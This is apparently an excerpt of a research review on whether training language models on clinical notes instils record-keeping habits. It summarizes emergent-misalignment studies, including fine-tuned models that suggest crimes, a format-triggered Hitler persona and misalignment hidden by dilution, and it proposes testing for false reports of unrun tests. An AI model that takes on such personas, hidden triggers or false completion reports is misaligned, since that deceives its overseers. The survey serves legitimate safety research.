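- A model carries a record-keeping habit into unrelated tasks.

The earlier cases, including the source patterns in Delphi-2M, strongly support the claim about prediction, and it seems to hold for language models too. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to examine ClinicalBERT, an early language model adapted to hospital notes. Some features responded to line breaks, list markers and section headings, and others to the placeholders left where software had removed identifying details. The paper suggests that these patterns may correlate with outcomes, for example through how densely staff document a stay, and its method subtracts the features' influence during fine-tuning.

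### Which models have trained on real notes

A language model can learn habits directly from hospital records only if it was trained on them. *ClinicalMamba* (2024) lists several models that were, including ClinicalBERT, NYUTron and GatorTron. The ClinicalMamba model can process 16,000 tokens at once, enough for more than 98% of the hospital visits in MIMIC-III. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024) tested ClinicLLM, which was trained only on one health system's notes, on predicting readmission. Researchers have used such models mostly to predict outcomes and extract facts, not as general assistants.

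A more recent study used a model closer to a modern chatbot. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued training Qwen3.5-9B, an open general-purpose model, on 378,035 notes from 192 small US family practices.

Many models described as medical have learned from sources other than clinical records. Ronaghi and colleagues cite a study of memorization in medical models trained mainly on research papers and clinical guidelines. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight Qwen models to German medicine with 7.3 million web documents. They also describe work that fine-tunes models on synthetic reasoning generated from a database of medical facts.

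The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish their full training data, so outsiders can't tell how many real clinical notes it contains. US law prohibits the unauthorized disclosure of identifiable health information, so the public web probably contains few complete patient charts. A chatbot can still learn what a clinical note looks like from textbooks, published cases and blank templates, so writing like a hospital doctor doesn't prove that it learned from hospital records.

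### Writing like the record

Ronaghi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training on notes teaches a model to reproduce their artifacts. They gave their model a patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice, and had it write a note. In 95.9% of attempts, the note included a passage of at least 30 tokens copied exactly from that patient's training notes.

Template text made up 36% of the copied tokens overall and about 87.5% of those in the review of systems, where doctors list symptoms by part of the body. Much of this section is stock denials, such as "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". A model that writes this line from habit can record a denial the patient never made, as can a form with "no" already selected.

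Copy-forward seems to matter too. Of the copied passages that revealed something specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues think copying probably increased memorization, but they would need to train a second model on notes without the duplicates to confirm it.

How much the model copied depended heavily on the prompt. It copied 4.8% of the text it wrote when given only details such as the patient's age, sex and occupation, and 85.6% when given the opening sections of the patient's latest note. The study measured privacy risks in a model that had not been further trained as an assistant, so it doesn't show how the model would answer ordinary questions.

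Doll and colleagues found that models can acquire a medical style before the knowledge to match. They tested each of their eight models at 18 points during training. An AI judge's preference for the adapted models reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but the judge's ratings of separate qualities also fit the pattern, with clarity and helpfulness leveling off early while factual accuracy kept improving. Because the training text came from the web, the result shows how quickly style changes but doesn't address hospital record-keeping habits.

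Training on clinical notes could also change how firmly a model states a diagnosis. Notes written to guard against lawsuits might teach it to hedge, while discharge codes that list "probable" conditions as if they were confirmed might teach it to overstate its certainty. No published study seems to have compared the same language model's hedging, confidence or readiness to diagnose before and after training on real notes.

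*Possible or Definite?* (2026) provides a suitable test, which measures whether a model preserves a note's uncertainty when it summarizes the note or rewrites it for patients. The main score is the share of retained diagnoses that keep their original level of certainty. For example, if a summary retains eight of a note's ten uncertain diagnoses but presents two of those eight as definite, the score is 6/8, or 75%. Running the test on both the original Qwen3.5-9B and Ronaghi and colleagues' version would show whether training on family-practice notes had changed how well the model preserves uncertainty.

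### Stigmatizing language

Clinicians' note-writing habits can include wording that suggests blame or doubt, such as writing that a patient is "noncompliant" or "claims" to be in pain. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* warns that colleagues can copy such terms into later notes, as they copy mistaken diagnoses.

Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 preprint in which researchers tested 107 models on 35 tasks using real clinical data. They scanned the models' reasoning for stigmatizing terms with software that a psychiatrist had validated, and found such terms in 84% of the 3,745 combinations of model and task. The terms were still infrequent, as the average rates that the summary gives for different groups of models were only about 2%.

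If medical training taught models this language, medical models should use it more than general models do. Their rate was 1.80%, compared with 2.00% for general models, and the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence against the idea, because many medical models may have trained on papers rather than notes.

Some of the models' stigmatizing language probably came from the notes in the prompt. In about 20% of combinations, the models used more of it than the notes contained. Better instructions reduced the rate by up to 92%, so the habit seems fairly easy to suppress. Models with higher rates also tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.30), but weaker models may do worse on both.

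Stigmatizing language can also affect a model's decisions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine leading models invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. In one version, a man "still has 10/10 pain", while in another he "is insisting" that it is still a 10. The vital signs and test results were identical, but the models tended to choose less intensive care when the wording was stigmatizing. One stigmatizing sentence could be enough, and more had a larger effect. Asking the models to rewrite the case in neutral language first did little to help.

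Huang and colleagues scored more intensive care as better, which may not always be true, but the change in wording shouldn't have affected the decision either way. Doctors respond similarly to such wording, so the models may have learned the association from human writing. They could have learned it from newspapers rather than hospital records, because "claims" and "insists" suggest doubt there too. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues examined 36,000 patient descriptions by two general-purpose reasoning models and found racial and gender stereotypes about disease, which also have many possible sources.

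### When narrow training changes broad behavior

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on hospital or other institutional records and then tested for changed behavior on unrelated tasks. The case for general dispositions therefore rests on analogy with other kinds of fine-tuning.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

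They then asked the models 44 questions on a range of topics and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the models trained on wrong advice became misaligned, and those trained on correct advice did not. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

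*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often models fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects. The researchers asked 168 questions, eight times each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models and that larger models were more susceptible. Stopping the training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. But Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so size can't be the only factor.

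Experiments with harmless data are a closer comparison for hospital templates, which aren't malicious. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. This also caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes another finding by Betley and colleagues, that models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century then reasoned as if they were in that century, even about other subjects. In one version, the training data were nineteenth-century bird names. Like hospital artifacts, old bird names reflect when and where someone was writing, so they are a closer comparison to those artifacts than bad medical advice is.

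Relatively few training examples can be enough to change a model's behavior. Another dataset in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. These 90 make up only 3% of the dataset, and all of them ask for the answer in an unusual format. After training on this mixture, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format, but behaved normally otherwise.

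### Inferring the author

The usual explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of authors during its original training. Fine-tuning then strengthens whichever kind would best explain the new text. A simplified version treats this as a calculation of odds:

odds after training = odds before × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Here the odds compare two possible authors, and each R is how many times more likely the first author is than the second to write a given training example. As an invented example, suppose a malicious author is 50 times as likely as a sincere one to give a wrong health answer, and the odds of malice start at 1 to 10,000. After three wrong answers, the odds are 12.5 to 1 in favor of malice. The model then behaves as a malicious author would, including on other subjects. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the calculation explains why a narrow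 dataset could have broad effects.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing GPT-4o's internal state before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

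The effect of hospital text is harder to predict. A line such as "negative for chest pain" might be only 1.1 times as likely from a careless doctor as from a careful one, so three such lines would raise the odds of carelessness by about a third. A hundred would raise them nearly 14,000-fold if there were no evidence of care. But notes also contain careful work, which lowers the odds, and copies of the same line aren't independent evidence.

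American clinics use this template for notes, so the model could also learn it as a convention without inferring anything about the doctor's character. Training would then encourage this style in notes but not elsewhere. Nobody has reported an internal feature for a hospital author that changes a model's behavior on other subjects.

How far a trained trait spreads may be partly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often models showed a trait in the subject they trained on and in other subjects. The relationship was often close to a straight line after a transformation of the two rates:

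z(rate in another subject) = a + b × z(rate in the training subject)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of −1 for a and 1 for b, a trait that appeared in 84% of answers on the training subject would appear in 50% of answers on the other subject, and one that appeared in 50% would appear in 16%. To apply this to hospital habits, researchers would first have to measure a and b for them.

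*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on one task could make the effects of later fine-tuning spread more widely. A hospital that fine-tunes a model several times therefore can't assume that each round will have the same effect as it would on a model that hasn't been fine-tuned before.

### Dilution and later training

Most of these datasets were uniform, and researchers chose them because they expected a clear effect. Hospital notes, by contrast, contain documentation artifacts mixed with sound medicine. The notes would also be a small part of a general model's training data, and developers would train the model further afterward.

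Diluting bad training data with good data weakens emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once wrong answers made up 25% of the data. For insecure code, the threshold was 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before behavior changed on the 44 test questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding ordinary chat data to other bad-advice datasets, including medical advice, didn't eliminate misalignment.

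Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting the training data can hide the problem without removing it. They trained models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked questions unrelated to coding. In half of the tests, they told the models to give their answers as Python code, which resembled the training data.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, code format |
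|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The subject of a prompt can also trigger misaligned answers. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It then gave no misaligned answers to a bored user on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

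Accidental patterns in ordinary training data resemble hospital artifacts more closely than poisoned recipes do. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd habits of the open model Tülu 3 to its public fine-tuning data. For example, 85% of the data's about 2,000 uses of the word "elucidate" were in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unwanted code. Only 220 of 940,000 examples (0.02%) taught the model that the research institute Ai2 had made it, but it sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

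Formatting also affected behavior. Tülu 3's training data included information-extraction exercises with headings such as "Context:" and one-word answers. When researchers formatted reasoning questions the same way, without asking for short answers, the model's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. The formatting barely affected another model that hadn't trained on these exercises. A model trained on clinical templates might similarly become terse when a form looks like a chart, regardless of the form's subject.

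Murray and colleagues also tested a cause directly. About 250 training examples had taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, and it had begun to reject true claims in the same format, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims, made this mistake less often. This is strong evidence that small accidents in training data can affect behavior outside the setting the data was meant for. But these habits depend on cues in the prompt, so they are not a general change in character.

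Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, put misleading patterns into 10% or 90% of the fine-tuning data. Models often did worse when more of the data contained these patterns, but not always, and no training method was best for every task.

Later training can remove much of the effect. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which nearly eliminated its misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked almost as well. When Dubiński and colleagues added 10,000 examples of helpful chat, misalignment fell to near zero on ordinary prompts and to 0.41% with the code format. But Tülu 3 still tended to invent the results of calculations when a question used mathematical formatting, even after reinforcement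 learning on mathematics.

If habits learned from hospital records behave the same way, they are most likely to reappear when a prompt resembles a hospital note. A safety test made up only of everyday questions could miss them.

### Labeling the habit or its source

Inoculation prompting tries to stop an unwanted trait from spreading by describing it during training. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. A model trained this way normally learns both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model still often used capitals but replied in English when the instruction was removed.

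This is probably because the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. If it raises the probability of the next word from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on that word falls from about 2.3 to 0.1, so changing the model's general behavior could reduce the loss only slightly further. Because the instruction already explains the Spanish, the text also gives little evidence about its author.

The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, unusual tastes and cheating on tasks. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was added to the training examples, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. The instruction had to describe the trait, and a similar one that only said the model writes code had no such effect. To inoculate a model against hospital habits, developers would therefore need to know what the habits are. They might add "This note contains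 template findings that nobody checked", but nobody has reported trying this.

A second 2025 paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the method can overshoot. In one test with deliberately simple traits, a strong instruction pushed the model away from the trait instead of just preventing the model from learning it.

The label can also become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" when training models on the Hitler data. Most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler nearly every time when given that instruction, but rarely or never without it, even in the unusual format. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Training on the model's own answers, or including its reasoning, reduced such effects in other tests but didn't eliminate them.

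This result would be awkward for a hospital, because the label might keep chart habits out of unrelated work but strengthen them in prompts about charts, where the hospital would use the model.

Explaining a bad habit isn't a reliable alternative to labeling it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model trained on synthetic documents meant to change its association between cheating on tasks and broader misalignment. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, and mixing them with more ordinary text made the misalignment slightly worse.

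Metadata conditioning labels each training document with its source instead of describing a trait. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document begins with its web address for the first 90% of training. The last 10% omits the addresses so that the model also works without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Broad topic and quality labels made no noticeable difference, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finely graded quality scores also sped up training.

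These studies measured how fast models learn, not whether models limit a source's habits to text with that source's label. They do suggest that "hospital note" may be too broad a label to be useful, and that developers should try naming the clinic, note type and template. The unlabeled final stage of training could cause problems if it included notes, because the model would then see their habits without a label to explain them.

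### A direct test

Ronaghi and colleagues' model is the closest starting point, because it was trained on real notes and researchers can compare it with the original Qwen3.5-9B. But any difference could come from the medical content, the writing style or just the extra training. A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same notes with and without the templates and copied text. TRACE, the program that shortens charts, could produce the version without them, although some facts would be harder to follow. Another copy could be trained on an equal amount of non-medical text.

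The researchers would then give every copy the same assistant training and test for a specific habit in unrelated work. For example, they could give each model software logs in which three of five planned tests have run and count how often it reports all five as complete. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that models with similar overall misalignment can behave badly in different ways, so a general misalignment score might not detect a habit like this. Half of the logs should look like ordinary software logs and half like clinical notes. If the model trained on the original notes made more false reports only on the logs that look like clinical notes, it would have learned a habit tied to that format. More false reports on both kinds of log would be evidence of a general disposition.
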